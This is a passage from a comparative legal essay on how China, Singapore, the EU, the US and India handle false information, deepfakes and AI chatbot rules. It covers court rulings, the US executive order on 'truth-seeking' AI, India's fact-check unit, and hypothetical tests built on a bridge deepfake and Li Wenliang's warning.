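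In August 2025, Mendez ruled against both laws. He found that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also found that the distribution law violated the First Amendment, partly because the state had less restrictive options, such as publicly rebutting a false video. The rulings leave voters with less protection against a convincing fake released the night before an election, when there is little time to rebut it. But they also prevent a state government from deciding which political videos deceive people about its own candidates.

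### The federal order on "truth-seeking" AI

The federal government has used its purchasing power instead. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models must answer factual questions accurately and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

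That instruction is better than anything in China's national standard on generative AI, and it would have suited the early reports from Wuhan.

The neutrality principle is harder to defend. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the government was pressing its own views on AI companies in the name of neutrality. The criticism is fair, because researchers can study whether unconscious bias exists and how much it matters, and classifying the concept as dogma partly prejudges the answer.

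The order still differs from the Chinese rules because it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. A company that refuses the terms loses the government as a customer but can keep offering its chatbot to the public. The order could also affect public chatbots if companies find it cheaper to train one model for everybody. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies mainly on documents from vendors and a way for users to report bad answers, so the order may have little effect on the models themselves.

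The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could have a wider influence. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the proposal emphasizes telling consumers about politically motivated steering rather than banning it, and a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Disclosure would help someone who wants to know why a chatbot avoids a subject, but officials would still have to decide which answers count as steered.

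### India's fact-check unit

India came closer than the United States or the EU to letting a government department decide what is false online. In 2023, the central government amended its internet rules so that its own fact-check unit could identify claims about the government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a claim up risked losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organizations sued.

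Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. In March, the Supreme Court suspended the government's fact-checking unit one day after it was formally set up. In September, a third High Court judge, A.S. Chandurkar, agreed with the judge who had rejected the amendment, and the court struck it down. Chandurkar found the words "fake", "false" and "misleading" too vague. He also rejected the argument that the state must ensure citizens receive only information that the unit has not identified as false.

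The ruling concerned a power much like the one behind China's official refutations. It did not stop the government from publishing its own corrections, and officials can still order posts removed on other grounds. Even with a right of appeal, people often cannot challenge these orders because they never learn who removed a post or why. *In spotlight after HC ruling* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that the rules do not require anyone to inform affected users, and that a High Court had held that natural justice requires such notice.

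India also has laws that resemble China's. Its criminal code provides up to three years in prison for circulating a "rumour" or false information that is intended or likely to cause certain kinds of public alarm. But it exempts people who act in good faith and have reasonable grounds to believe what they say. The Disaster Management Act provides up to a year in prison for causing panic with a false alarm about a disaster.

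Courts sometimes limit such charges. In August 2026, the Madras High Court threw out a case against a man accused of spreading false information about a state minister. Sajeev (2026) reports in *False Social Media Posts Against Minister Not Offence* that the court required intent to cause alarm but left open the possibility of a defamation claim.

### India's 2026 rules on synthetic content

In February 2026, the Indian government added rules on realistic audio, images and video made or altered by computer. Tools that create such content must label it prominently and embed data in it. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The rules also cut the deadline for platforms to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to question a mistaken order.

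Before publication, providers of these tools must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful content, including deceptive depictions of a person or event. This duty resembles the filtering that China requires, but it doesn't cover a chatbot's written answers or require a model to pass a government test before the public can use it.

| Place | Who decides what is false | Who may be liable | When control applies | Appeal |
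|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Police, regulators, courts; platforms in practice | Users, platforms and AI providers | Before and after publication | Administrative review or court, usually after the penalty |
| Singapore | A minister, then possibly a court | Authors and platforms | Mostly after | Minister first, then High Court on narrow grounds |
| European Union | Platforms under their own rules; courts under national law | Large services for poor risk management; authors under national law | Risk measures and AI marks before; removal after | Platform complaint, dispute body or court |
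| United States | Mostly courts, in specific cases | Authors for harms such as fraud or defamation | Mostly after | Courts, with strong constitutional protection |
| India | Courts and police; officials through removal orders | Authors, and platforms that ignore orders | Mostly after; some filtering of synthetic media before | Courts, if the user learns of the order |

### The bridge video outside China

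The fake video of the Zhangjiajie bridge is a good test of whether China's rumor rules have anything in common with the laws of democracies.

A minister in Singapore could order Ma, who made the video, to attach a correction, and prosecutors could consider charges because Ma presumably knew that the bridge was standing. In India, prosecutors might charge Ma under the law on false disaster alarms, and the AI tool's provider should have tried to prevent the video or at least labeled it. In the EU, the provider would have to mark the file as AI-generated. Ma might not have to disclose that the video is a deepfake, since the AI Act exempts private, nonprofessional use. In the United States, the video would probably be legal if Ma committed no fraud and did not pretend that terrorists had attacked the bridge.

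China's rules therefore have something in common with those of democracies, several of which punish false alarms, require labels on AI content or expect companies to reduce the risks of their systems. China's restrictions on the bridge video are stricter than most, but they have a similar purpose.

### Li Wenliang's warning outside China

Li's message is a better test of the opposite claim, that China's rules differ from the others only in being stricter. The message was mostly accurate, Li believed it, and health officials had not confirmed it.

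In Singapore, the health minister could have ordered a correction to Li's message because the disease was not SARS, even though he had posted it in a private group. The correction might have falsely reassured people, but his warning would have stayed up beside it, and he could have challenged the order in court without first being detained or reprimanded. In the United States, police would have had no crime to charge him with. In the EU, no official could have declared the message false, although a platform might have removed it under its own rules.

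Private platforms can make the same mistake as the Wuhan police. In February 2021, after consulting health organizations, Facebook began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made. It dropped the ban that May, as investigations into the origin of the virus continued. While the ban lasted, users could still publish the claims elsewhere without being detained.

India offers the closest comparison. In April 2021, during a severe shortage of medical oxygen, a man in Amethi, Uttar Pradesh, asked on Twitter for an oxygen cylinder for his dying grandfather. Police opened a criminal case against him for spreading misleading information, on the grounds that the grandfather did not have COVID-19. Within days, the Supreme Court warned officials across the country against punishing people who asked for help online. The police in Wuhan had treated Li in much the same way, and China's top court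 also criticized them, but only in a nonbinding commentary.

Courts in the other countries can overrule the government, so China's approach differs from theirs in more than strictness. India's Supreme Court could give the police an order, the Bombay High Court could abolish the government's fact-check unit, and judges in California could strike down state laws. Lighter penalties in China would not give anyone outside the government that power, or remove the tests that a chatbot must pass before the public can use it. Singapore comes closest to China, since its ministers judge claims about their own work and its courts have rarely overruled them. It holds contested elections, but one party has governed it since 1959, so it is weak evidence for what democracies generally do.
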